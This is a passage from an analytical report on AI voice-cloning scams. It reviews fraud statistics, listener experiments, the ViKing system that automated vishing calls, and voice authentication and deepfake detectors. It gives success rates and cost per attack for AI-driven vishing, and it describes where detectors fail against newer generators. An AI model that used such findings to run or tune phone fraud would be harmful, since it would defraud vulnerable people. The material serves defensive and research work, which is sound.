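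Some similar frauds probably appear elsewhere in the table, because IC3 gives each complaint a single crime type. Its definition of extortion includes threats of physical harm, so a fake kidnapping could count as extortion. Payment orders from a fake executive generally belong under business email compromise, which can include requests made in a cloned voice, despite its name.

AI-related losses from distress scams, business email compromise, government impersonation and extortion come to about $45 million, or 5 per cent of the AI-related total. This is a high estimate of voice fraud losses in those categories, since many of the complaints will concern emails, messages or images. It leaves out investment fraud, where criminals use cloned voices of celebrities and executives in advertisements and video calls. The FBI does not say how much of the $632 million in AI-related investment fraud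 losses involved cloned voices.

The breakdown is also incomplete. The crime types in the FBI's AI tables add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $95 million unaccounted for.

AI-related complaints have an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The difference may come mainly from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which has very large losses, makes up 19 per cent of AI-related complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints. The higher average is therefore not good evidence that AI doubles what a fraudster can take.

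The figures don't show a trend either. The FBI notes in its comparison of complaints from people aged 60 and over that it did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024. The first figures for that age group are from 2025, with 3,143 complaints and $352 million in losses, or 39 per cent of all AI-related losses.

Dollar losses also leave out some of the harm. The FBI describes job applicants who use voice spoofing, and possibly deepfaked voices, in online interviews. They usually seem to want access to a company's private network. Victims reported almost $13 million in losses from AI-related employment fraud, but that figure reflects little of the harm an impostor could do with that access.

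### Under-reporting

Many fraud victims never report it. From a survey that Arshad cites, the polling company Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance estimated that 15 million American adults lost a total of about $68 billion to scams in 2025. That is more than three times the losses reported to IC3, even though IC3's total also includes cybercrimes that are not scams. Even if every IC3 complaint had come from a different one of those 15 million people, only about one in 15 would have complained.

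Victims who file complaints have typically lost more than those who don't. The Gallup estimates work out to about $4,500 a person, while the average loss in the IC3 data is $20,699. Someone who loses a few hundred dollars to a caller posing as a grandchild may see little point in reporting it, or may be too embarrassed to.

Gallup found that 12 per cent of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. Multiplying $68 billion by this share, which gives about $8 billion, would not produce a meaningful estimate of voice fraud. The 12 per cent is a share of scams, not of money, and it covers every use of AI that respondents noticed or suspected.

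The New York indictment suggests another gap in the loss figures. It alleges that a single group took $129 million over 20 months, or about $77 million a year if spread evenly. That is more than twice the FBI's 2025 figure of $30.3 million for all AI-related business email compromise. The two figures don't cover the same victims, since the indictment includes foreign companies that may never have contacted IC3. Some companies may also have reported the fraud without mentioning AI because they had not realised the voice was synthetic.

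The FBI's count is too low by an unknown amount because some victims don't recognise that AI was used. The FBI goes further for investment fraud, inferring that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved because AI-related complaints account for only $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

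The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects its own fraud reports. It recorded $7.9 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Adding this to the FBI's similar figure of $8.6 billion could count some losses twice, because a victim can report to both agencies. The FTC's total does not separate out losses involving cloned voices either.

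### Misattribution and vendor surveys

People often repeat the $893 million figure without defining it. AARP attributes it to scams that involve AI and gives two examples, distress calls in a cloned voice and investment frauds that use deepfakes. This description is accurate but doesn't show that distress calls account for less than 1 per cent of the money and investment fraud for 71 per cent.

The error is plainer in *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US*, an entry in the OECD's incident database. The entry's AI-generated summary cites the FBI and the FTC as saying that voice cloning scams cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the FBI's 2025 figures do not support that. The OECD cautions that the database does not represent its official views, but a search for voice cloning losses can still turn up the claim under the OECD's name.

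Companies that sell scam protection publish many of the other figures. They have an incentive to make the problem look large, and their definitions can be broad. Hiya, which sells call-screening services, reported in 2025 that one in four calls it reviewed contained AI-generated audio. It monitors unwanted calls through more than 100,000 of its own phone numbers, so the figure does not describe the calls an ordinary person receives. Hiya's account of AI use in scams also includes customised scripts and software that removes a caller's foreign accent, which a caller can use without imitating anyone.

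Surveys about losses can also produce very different results. Hiya's *Unmasking the truth behind scam phone calls* reports a 2024 survey of more than 12,000 consumers in six countries, in which 16 per cent said they had lost money to a phone scam in the past year. Gallup's figure of 15 million people is only about 6 per cent of American adults, even though its survey covered scams of every kind. The surveys differ in year and country, but such a large gap suggests that results depend heavily on who is surveyed and how the question is worded.

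The average loss in Hiya's survey was $2,257, and national averages ranged from $789 in the United Kingdom to $4,649 in Germany. A few answers can produce differences of that size. Suppose 2,000 people answered in one country and 320 of them (16 per cent) reported a loss. A single mistaken answer of $500,000 would raise the national average by about $1,560.

Technical claims can be just as hard to interpret. Arshad cites tests in which the security company McAfee used three seconds of audio to make a clone with an "85% match" to the original speaker. Without knowing how the match was measured, readers can't tell how many listeners would accept the clone, or whether the tests involved listeners at all.

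### What ordinary scam calls contain

Recordings of real calls avoid some of these problems, because researchers can examine what callers say instead of relying on victims' memories. *Robocalls* (2026) grouped automated calls with similar wording into campaigns. The largest US group contained 460 calls offering benefits or grants, 10.3 per cent of the total. Two more groups, totalling 484 calls, concerned business listings on Google. The five largest groups made up about 30 per cent of the calls, which shows how heavily callers reuse scripts.

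Outside the United States, the most common campaigns were about loans and debts, in Hindi and English. Typical words were "legal", "overdue" and "notice" in some campaigns and "prequalified" in another. "Press" was among the most common words in the US benefits campaign and one of the Google campaigns, presumably because the recording included an instruction to press a key.

None of the leading campaigns depends on the voice of someone the listener knows, so a cloned voice would add nothing to an offer of a government grant, for example. The campaigns rely on volume and a familiar type of offer or threat, and they can use one recording for thousands of calls.

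These proportions are shares of calls, not of money lost. A collection of automated calls will also contain few targeted frauds such as the one against Del Mastro, in which a person spends hours on a single victim. If the allegations are true, the New York case shows how much a small number of targeted calls can cost.

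## Experiments on people who hear synthetic callers

Experiments need to measure separately whether listeners notice a synthetic voice and whether they comply, because a person can suspect a voice is synthetic and still do what the caller asks, or believe it is human and hang up. This gap between suspicion and behaviour is older than realistic voice cloning. Tu, Doupé and colleagues found in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019) that people often go along with scam calls even while expressing suspicion.

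### Mistaking a clone for the speaker

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. A magician who was paid $150 had used the same company's software to fake President Biden's voice for a January 2024 robocall telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary.

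In the first of two tests, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words in each and judged whether the same person was speaking. They did not know that any of the voices were synthetic. For each type of pair, the researchers worked out how often each listener answered "same speaker". These are the medians:

| Pair of clips | Judged to be the same speaker |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
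| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two different people | 11.1% |

The last row shows that listeners weren't answering "same" to everything. That comparison was hard because the researchers had matched each speaker with the person whose speaker embedding was most similar. The clones were good but uneven. Of the listeners, 58.6 per cent accepted every pair of real clips from one person, but only 26.6 per cent accepted every pair that included a clone.

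In the second test, on naturalness, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated, after hearing two examples of each. They correctly identified 67.4 per cent of the real clips and 60.8 per cent of the clones. About one in five listeners did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips were easier to judge, but most were short, averaging about five seconds.

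Listeners who knew they were looking for synthetic speech caught about six clones in ten. Those who were asked only about the speaker's identity typically rejected about one clone in six. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions were different, but someone who answers the phone is closer to the second group, because they want to know who is calling and haven't been prompted to consider whether the voice is synthetic.

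### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

The share of clones that a listener catches can be misleading, since someone who calls every voice synthetic will catch them all. Researchers get round this with a sensitivity measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which also takes mistakes about real voices into account:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of synthetic clips that the listener calls synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of real clips they call synthetic. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

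Suppose a listener flags 84 per cent of the clones and 50 per cent of the real voices. Then *d*′ is 1 − 0 = 1. A more suspicious listener who flags 84 per cent of both catches just as many clones but has a *d*′ of 0, because their answers don't depend on whether the voice is real.

The measure helps to interpret a much larger experiment. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people on real recordings and speech from 138 synthesis systems. Compared with a similar study from 2021, accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but accuracy on real recordings had dropped from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller concludes that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have begun to distrust real speech.

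That explanation is incomplete, because listeners who had only become more suspicious would also have flagged more of the fakes. If their sensitivity had stayed at its 2021 level, the higher false alarm rate would have come with a hit rate of about 80 per cent rather than 71. More likely, the fakes improved while listeners grew warier, and the two changes roughly cancelled out in the hit rate. This fits Müller's comparison of systems, where listeners caught 75.4 to 76.8 per cent of the speech from older designs, but only 61.3 to 65.9 per cent of the speech from commercial services and from language models that predict audio step by step.

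Listeners had the most trouble telling clones from real voices in an experiment with carefully prepared clones. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 voices from about four minutes of speech each and played the clones and the real voices to 50 people in the UK. They tested whether clones can seem more human than real people, as some AI-generated faces do, and found that they don't. Listeners judged the clones to be human 58 per cent of the time and the real voices 62 per cent, according to Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone*.

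The table gives approximate values of *d*′, worked out from each study's overall percentages:

| Study | Synthetic clips called synthetic | Real clips called synthetic | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller's 2021 baseline | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |
| Müller | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |

The differences between studies are partly due to the recordings they used. Müller's collection includes many dated systems, while Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, real or synthetic, and regenerated flawed clones. This gave each clone the best chance of passing as real, but it may also have made the real speakers sound less human, since people normally breathe as they talk. A phone line would remove some of the same sounds, though the experiment did not test one.

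### Scam clips and the "unsure" answer

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to classify 16 clips as AI or human. Each clip lasted 10 to 15 seconds and resembled the opening of a scam call. The researchers recorded two American men reading four short scripts, once calmly and once urgently, and produced matching versions with two text-to-speech voices that did not imitate anyone.

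On average, participants classified only 37.5 per cent of the clips correctly. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as reliably worse than guessing, but they also report a *d*′ of about zero, which means that participants could not tell the voices apart. These descriptions conflict, because listeners could only do reliably worse than guessing if they heard a difference and attached the labels the wrong way round, which would make *d*′ negative.

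Most of the conflict comes from the scoring. Participants could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong, so 50 per cent is the wrong benchmark for guessing. If people answered "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest, they would get half of those guesses right and score 37.5 per cent overall.

The true share of "unsure" answers was probably somewhat lower. Bhatti and colleagues give the most common answer for each clip and how many people chose it, so between 38 and 71 of the 352 answers must have been "unsure". Participants were right in 42 to 47 per cent of the remaining answers. This is slightly below half, but with only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, a few misleading clips could explain it. The study is good evidence that these listeners could not tell the voices apart, but it does not reliably show that they did worse than chance.

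Many participants explained that they took an "um", a pause or an audible breath as a sign of a human speaker. The researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so these did not distinguish them. Participants also took flat or very clean delivery as a sign of AI, which led them to mistake human readers for AI. AI was the most common label for five of the eight human clips. Security awareness training made little difference. Participants who had taken it got 9.6 clips wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

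### Voices that the listener knows

None of these listeners knew the speakers personally. Lavan and colleagues, for example, took their speakers from a research database and recruited their listeners online. A relative might notice a wrong rhythm that a stranger would miss, or might hear what they expect to hear, especially if the call frightens them.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), one of the few studies to test a familiar voice, describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call that used the cloned voice and appeared to come from the first person's phone number. The combination of voice and number was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work best in a family emergency. The only quick defence they saw was a code word agreed in advance.

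With seven calls and no comparison group, the experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the number on the screen. A useful comparison group would get the same call from the same number, but in a stranger's voice. If they complied nearly as often, the number and the story would explain most of the compliance.

### A survey of 4,100 adults

Earlier work tested whether people notice synthetic callers. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested whether people comply with them. They recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet, and interviewed another 12 in depth. They compared six voice systems: Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. Recordings of human callers served as the control. Four of the eight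 researchers worked at Meta, which made Llama Full Duplex.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 37 groups, and each group heard one recording or read one transcript. The five scam scenarios were a MasterCard account problem, a Gmail account problem, a donation request, a story about a grandmother and the police, and a call from a sister in distress. The sister's call used a cloned voice from ElevenLabs. Participants rated the caller on five-point scales for qualities such as persuasiveness and human-likeness, and said whether they would comply.

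The headline results count people as complying if they answered "yes" or "unsure". By this measure, 16.5 per cent complied across the five scams, and the highest rate was 36.1 per cent, for the cloned sister. The share who said they would do what the caller asked is therefore lower.

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' own summary, compares the scenarios by odds:

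| Scenario | Odds of compliance, compared with MasterCard | Rates for particular voices |
|---|---|---|
| MasterCard | 1 | |
| Gmail | no significant difference | |
| Donation | about 3 | 32.6%, human voice |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 | 24.1%, human voice |
| Sister in distress | 5.33 | 36.1%, ElevenLabs clone |

Odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who don't, so 5.33 times the odds doesn't mean 5.33 times as many people. The call from the sister had a compliance rate of 36.1 per cent, which gives odds of 0.565. Dividing by 5.33 gives odds of 0.106 for MasterCard, or a compliance rate of just under 10 per cent. The rate for the sister's call was a little under four times that.

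Each group was also fairly small, with about 110 people if the 4,100 were split evenly into 37. That gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 36.1 per cent. The gap between the results for the cloned sister and for a human asking for a donation is well within that margin.

Of the six systems, Sesame came closest to a human caller. With neutral content, participants rated it significantly more human-like than Llama Full Duplex, Gemini and Advanced Voice Mode. They rated both Sesame and the ElevenLabs clone about as human-like as a real person. Ratings of all the AI voices fell when the content became a scam. Ratings of transcripts also fell, so the words made people suspicious even without a voice.

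That suspicion did little to help participants tell AI callers from human ones. They identified the AI callers as AI 70.3 per cent of the time, but they also labelled human callers as AI 54.2 to 75.7 per cent of the time, depending on the recording. This puts *d*′ between about −0.2 and 0.4. Of the AI callers, they identified Sesame least often, at 66.3 per cent.

Experience with AI didn't appear to help either. People who never used AI identified 54.4 per cent of the AI voices, and frequent users identified 51.2 per cent. Both figures are well below 70.3 per cent, perhaps because they also include people who read transcripts.

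### Script against voice

Help Net Security summed up the survey in the headline *The Script, Not the Voice, Is What Makes AI Voice Phishing Work* (2026), which the call-security company SecureLogix republished. The data are stronger evidence that the script matters than that the voice does not.

The clearest evidence that the script affects compliance comes from the MasterCard, Gmail and donation calls. All three used the same five AI voices, but the odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation. The difference must therefore come from the request and how the caller phrased it.

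Heiding and colleagues also found that persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other rating, whether or not participants believed the caller was human. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because persuasiveness ratings cover delivery as well as words, and they correlated with ratings of trustworthiness and human-likeness. People who have just decided to help a caller are also likely to describe the caller as persuasive, so the rating may partly reflect the decision it is supposed to predict.

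The call from the sister combined the most emotional story with a cloned voice, so its result cannot separate the effects of the two. Everyone in the group heard the same recording, so it could not have been the voice of each participant's own sister. The result shows how people respond to the idea of a sister in trouble, but it does not measure the effect of recognising her voice, which is the reason for cloning it.

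Other experiments have varied the voice on its own, though not in scams. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and his colleagues had AI callers discuss politics by phone with about 4,300 American adults. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that using a male or female voice made no meaningful difference to how far people changed their views. People changed their views more on defence spending than on aid to the poor.

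A voice can influence a listener who doesn't recognise it. A study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* found that people are more easily persuaded by voices similar to their own, according to Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*. Lavan and colleagues found that AI-generated voices sounded more dominant than human ones, and some also sounded more trustworthy.

Several of the people Heiding and colleagues interviewed said the sound of the AI calls made them suspicious, while the same conversation seemed less artificial as text.

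The evidence suggests that the script matters more than the voice when a caller poses as a stranger, as long as the voice is good enough not to distract. If the caller claims to be a relative, the voice may be what makes the script believable. Testing that would require playing people the same emergency story in a familiar cloned voice and in an unfamiliar one, which none of these experiments did.

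### ViKing and live calls

An earlier experiment had people talk to an AI caller instead of listening to a recording. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built ViKing, a cascaded system that joined commercial speech recognition, a GPT‑4 model and ElevenLabs speech. It used ElevenLabs' ready-made voices and did not clone anyone's voice.

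The 240 participants played a secretary at a fictitious company and had a sheet of invented information about it. Each received three calls from ViKing, without knowing that the callers were automated. Two calls were harmless, such as one from a courier who needed an address. In the third, the caller tried to get a chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number.

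ViKing obtained the information from 124 participants, or 52 per cent. The direct number was the easiest to get, with 49 successes in 80 attempts, followed by the social security number with 40 and the password with 35. Figueiredo and colleagues also gave successive groups of 60 participants stronger warnings:

| What participants knew beforehand | Number who disclosed the information |
|---|---|
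| They should behave professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of such information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| The company had already suffered phone attacks, and staff had to protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Naming the specific kinds of information to protect helped most, lowering the rate by 20 points. The story of earlier attacks lowered it by only another five. None of the warnings required participants to recognise a synthetic voice. Of the 116 people who did not give ViKing the requested information, 48 put the caller off rather than refusing outright, for example by asking for an email or offering to transfer the call to a colleague.

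Age had no significant effect on disclosure in the ViKing experiment, though older participants tended to disclose slightly less. Barrington and colleagues also found no effect of age on noticing clones. These findings give little reassurance about elderly people, who report a large share of fraud losses. The average ViKing participant was 37 and the oldest was 68, and 95 per cent described themselves as at least competent with technology. The summary of the 2026 survey compares participants by their use of AI, not by age.

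ViKing succeeded less often in longer calls. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a long conversation gives people more chances to spot the fraud. A simpler explanation is that the system ended the call once it had the information, so successful calls were bound to be shorter.

### From an experiment to a real call

ViKing's 52 per cent and the survey's 16.5 per cent measure different things. Survey participants heard or read someone else's conversation and then said what they would do. ViKing spoke to its participants directly, and the study recorded what they did, but they were in a role where their job was to help callers and the secrets were not their own. The requests also differed between the two studies.

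Neither figure can be applied to real calls. Survey participants aren't frightened and have nothing to lose, so their stated intentions may underestimate what a panicked parent would do. They may also overestimate compliance, because agreeing on a questionnaire takes one click, while sending money takes many steps during which the victim can stop, ring the relative or meet a sceptical bank clerk. The 16.5 per cent is also a share of study participants, not of calls placed, and most people who are called never hear the request because they ignore unknown numbers or hang up early.

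The researchers point out in their summary that a success rate of even 5 per cent over millions of calls would transform the economics of fraud, but nothing in the survey suggests that real calls would reach that rate.

Taking part in a study also changes how people listen. Participants asked to decide whether a caller is a machine will consider the possibility, which probably explains some of the false alarms about human callers. Figueiredo and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the nature of the calls, but could recruit only people who had agreed in advance to studies involving deception. Of the 1,099 people who responded, 781 withdrew before finishing.

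*Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reports an experiment on romance scams in which bots persuaded 46 per cent of people to install a suspicious app, compared with 18 per cent for human scammers. Installing such an app has more at stake than answering a form. Romance scams build trust over many exchanges, so the result provides little evidence about a single urgent phone call, but it does make it harder to assume that bots can't be more persuasive than human fraudsters.

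### What speech-native models change

ViKing's live calls showed two weaknesses of a cascade. It stopped listening while it was talking, so participants could not interrupt it. When they spelled out a password or read out a long number, it often mistook a pause between characters for the end of the answer and interrupted them. A full-duplex model listens while it talks, so people can interrupt it, and it should be better at detecting when an answer has ended.

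However, better timing would have directly prevented few of ViKing's failures. Technical faults caused only 4 of the 116, and nearly all the others came from people who refused the caller's request or put it off. Better timing could still help indirectly by making people trust the caller more. About 68 per cent of participants considered the conversations realistic, and the attack worked more often on those who did. It is unknown how much timing contributed to this, and none of these experiments compares a cascade with a speech-native model in live calls using the same script.

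The survey included speech-native systems only as recordings, so participants never experienced how the systems reacted to them. Llama Full Duplex was less human-like than Sesame even with neutral content, so the ability to listen and speak at the same time evidently doesn't guarantee a convincing voice.

Live imitation doesn't require a speech-native model either. With voice conversion software, a person talks and the program changes only the sound of the voice. Notebookcheck cites a measurement by the company Koe AI in which one such program added about 20 milliseconds of delay on an ordinary desktop processor. The fraudster supplies the timing, the emotion and the answers to unexpected questions. A speech-native model could replace that person, which would make it possible to place many calls at once.

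The listening tests and the survey used only English speech. ViKing's components worked best in English, and Figueiredo and colleagues recruited only people whose main language was English. Fraudsters already choose victims by language. In April 2026, Bavarian police reported three successful frauds in one afternoon in which the callers spoke Russian to Russian-speaking pensioners. Notebookcheck takes the callers' flexible replies as a sign that they were human. A model fluent in many languages would remove the need to find such callers, but it is not known whether listeners would find it as convincing in Russian as in English. Accent may matter too. Neil Kirk, a psychologist who led research on voice fraud at Abertay University, says in the university's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* that voices with authentic local accents make these scams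 much harder to detect.

The evidence that these attacks cost little is stronger. Each successful ViKing attack cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how well participants had been warned. Multiplying by the success rates gives about $0.39 per attempt. If only one real call in 200 succeeded, each success would cost about $77, far less than the thousands of dollars that victims of distress calls have reported losing.

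Heiding and colleagues estimated more cautiously that a human caller paid US wages would lose the fraudster $27 an hour, while Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would each earn the fraudster $1 to $3 an hour. The other three systems would lose money. The comparison depends heavily on the human callers' wages, and fraudsters who pay much less than US wages may already make a profit.

Profits this small are sensitive to prices. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT‑Live's voice layer, or $3 an hour, which is as much as the highest of these profits. Heiding and colleagues also estimate that developing such a system costs about $16,120. Recovering that cost with ElevenLabs would take 226 days of continuous calling, one call at a time, or about 23 days with ten simultaneous calls at the same hourly profit per call.

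## Voice authentication and automatic detection of synthetic speech

Some banks let customers confirm their identity over the phone by speaking. They use automatic speaker verification, software that tests whether two recordings sound like the same person. It does not test whether the speech is synthetic, so a good voice clone can pass. A business that relies on this software also needs a synthetic speech detector. The measured error rates of these detectors range from a fraction of 1 per cent to no better than guessing.

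### Enrolment, similarity and threshold

A voice check starts with enrolment. The customer speaks for a short time, and the system computes a speaker embedding from the recording and stores it. On later calls, it compares this embedding, *e*, with the caller's, *c*, using a threshold, *t*, set in advance:

accept the caller if similarity(*e*, *c*) ≥ *t*

The system's false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that succeed, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine customers' attempts that fail. A higher threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. Random guessing gives an EER of 50 per cent.

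In the invented example below, similarity scores follow bell curves. The scores average 0.70 for genuine customers, 0.10 for strangers and 0.57 for clones. The standard deviation is 0.10 for strangers and 0.05 for the other two groups.

| Threshold | Genuine customers rejected | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 92% |
| 0.60 | 2.3% | under 0.001% | 27% |
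| 0.65 | 16% | under 0.001% | 5% |

This check has an EER of 0.003 per cent against strangers, at a threshold of 0.50. Against clones, the two error rates meet at a threshold of 0.635, and the EER is 9.7 per cent. An EER describes performance against only one set of impostors, so a low EER against human strangers is little guide to performance against clones. Raising the threshold keeps out more clones, but it also starts to lock out customers who have a cold or a bad line.

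The averages in the example are close to measured ones. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested three cloning systems against a leading speaker verification model. The model's false acceptance rate with genuine speech was 0.01 per cent, but it accepted many clones. Their average similarity to the target was above 0.55, while genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. The clones were made from 10 to 30 minutes of speech, which is easy to find for a podcaster but not for most bank customers.

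Voice cloning directly threatens authentication systems that measure speaker similarity, because developers grade clones by the same measure. A cloning system that improves on this measure is also likely to get better at fooling a bank that uses a similar model. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) concluded that attacks using only seconds of audio can already defeat some commercial systems, including ones for high-security banking.

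### How banks and their suppliers are responding

Banks are reconsidering how they identify customers now that AI can imitate a voice, a face and habits such as typing speed, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026). There is little public information about individual banks, so it is hard to say how many still accept a voice alone as proof of identity.

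McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that the suppliers Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop have added detection of fraud and automated agents that runs throughout a call. A caller who passes a check at the start would then still be checked when asking for a transfer.

Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the European Union's AI Act leaves a serious gap in the rules on identity verification, and that American bankers should take note.

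### How detectors look for traces of synthesis

Passive detectors search a recording for traces that synthesis leaves by accident, unlike watermark detectors, which look for a signal deliberately added during generation. King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that all current passive detectors have the same two parts. One extracts features from the sound, and the other, a classifier, turns them into a score for how likely the speech is to be genuine.

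Engineers designed some of the features by hand, such as measures of how energy is spread across frequencies. Others come from large neural networks that learned the general patterns of speech from huge collections of real recordings. Developers then train the classifier on clips labelled real or fake, and often adjust the feature network at the same time. Many of the most accurate systems average the scores of several detectors.

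A detector trained on real and fake clips learns whatever separates them, even if the difference is irrelevant. In two widely used collections, the real clips had longer silences at the beginning and end, so a detector could score well by measuring silence. King argues more generally that training on known fakes makes a detector too specific to the generators that produced them. Some detectors even miss speech from a generator in their own training data after someone makes a small change to it.

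One remedy is to make training depend less on examples of fake speech. A "one-class" detector learns a tight boundary around real speech and treats anything outside it as suspicious, whatever produced it. This makes sense in principle, but real speech also varies a great deal, and King thinks every detector will inevitably label some of it as fake.

Neural audio codecs leave their own traces in speech. A detector trained on real speech passed through such codecs performed well on fakes from an unfamiliar codec-based text-to-speech model. It had evidently learned to recognise the codec rather than the synthesis. This currently helps detect speech from speech-native models such as Moshi, whose output comes from a codec. It will stop helping if phone and internet calls also adopt neural codecs, because genuine callers' speech would then carry the same traces.

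### ASVspoof 5 and unfamiliar generators

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which research teams and companies compete to detect synthetic speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2026) analyses the results of the fifth challenge, which attracted 53 teams. The recordings come from almost 2,000 people reading aloud, each with their own equipment. The 16 kinds of fake in the final test differed from those in the training data.

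Four of the top five teams in the group allowed to use large pre-trained speech models later agreed to test their systems on other collections. Each test contained 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips.

| Test material | EER, lowest to highest of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet calls | 13.1–25.6% |
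| ASVspoof 2021, compressed deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

The systems did best on the most recent collection and worse on fakes up to nine years older. How hard a fake is to detect evidently depends more on its unfamiliarity than on its quality. Within the challenge, too, teams restricted to the official training data had the most trouble detecting fakes from MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, and the least trouble with those from two modern voice-cloning systems.

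A telephone line needs to verify the speaker and detect fakes, so the challenge also ranked systems that do both. With each rate written as a proportion, the organisers scored them as follows:

cost = 1.58 × (customers rejected) + 0.16 × (strangers accepted) + 0.84 × (fakes accepted)

The best entry scored 0.07, on a scale where a system that accepted everyone would score 1. A system would get the same score by accepting about 8 per cent of fakes or by rejecting about 4 per cent of customers, if it made no other errors.

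Both this score and the EER overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because the organisers choose the threshold after seeing the right answers, whereas a bank has to choose it beforehand. When Wang, Delgado and colleagues applied a threshold fixed in advance, the entry that had been best at separating real from fake gave every clip the same verdict because its scores were on the wrong scale. A simple formula largely corrected this, but a buyer looking only at the EER would not have known about the problem.

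### Tests on the generators of 2025 and 2026

Commercial detectors now have much lower reported error rates on the same challenge data. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's paper on its own product, gives an EER of 0.14 per cent and cites figures of 0.38 to 0.79 per cent for four competitors, although it is unclear exactly which part of the data the competitors' figures cover. ASVspoof 5 dates from 2024, so developers have had time to adapt to the kinds of fake speech it contains. The cross-tests show that low error on one collection is weak evidence of low error on others.

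In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published detectors, without retraining them, on speech from ten newer systems. Seven of the systems generate speech and three do voice conversion. One of the seven, Chroma, is a speech-native dialogue model that can clone a voice, so it is close to what an impersonator might use in a live call.

The best of the eight detectors had an equal error rate (EER) of 28.98 per cent. Three others had EERs above 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. The kind of system that was harder to detect varied by detector, but all eight had EERs of at least 41 per cent on speech from Seed‑VC, a voice conversion system, perhaps because its output keeps much of the rhythm and detail of the original human recording. The clips lasted at most four seconds, and the test did not include commercial detectors, which may do better.

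Results also vary widely between generators. In *RVCBench* (2026), the open detector AASIST had an EER of 49.3 per cent on the generator MOSS but 11.0 per cent on MOSS‑v1.5, and 13.7 per cent on Fish but 3.3 per cent on Fish S2. Going by the names, the later version was easier to detect in both pairs. Progress in speech synthesis doesn't always make detection harder, and a detector's error on one version of a generator is a poor guide to its error on the next.

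Fakes that people have circulated are even harder to detect than laboratory ones. Researchers often measure performance on these fakes by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a benchmark of deepfakes collected in 2024, mainly from social media, on which the AUC of audio detectors fell by about half. A drop of that size would leave a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. The paper also notes that most detectors are designed to analyze complete recordings, whereas a detector on a live call must decide while the caller is still talking.

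### Phone lines and background noise

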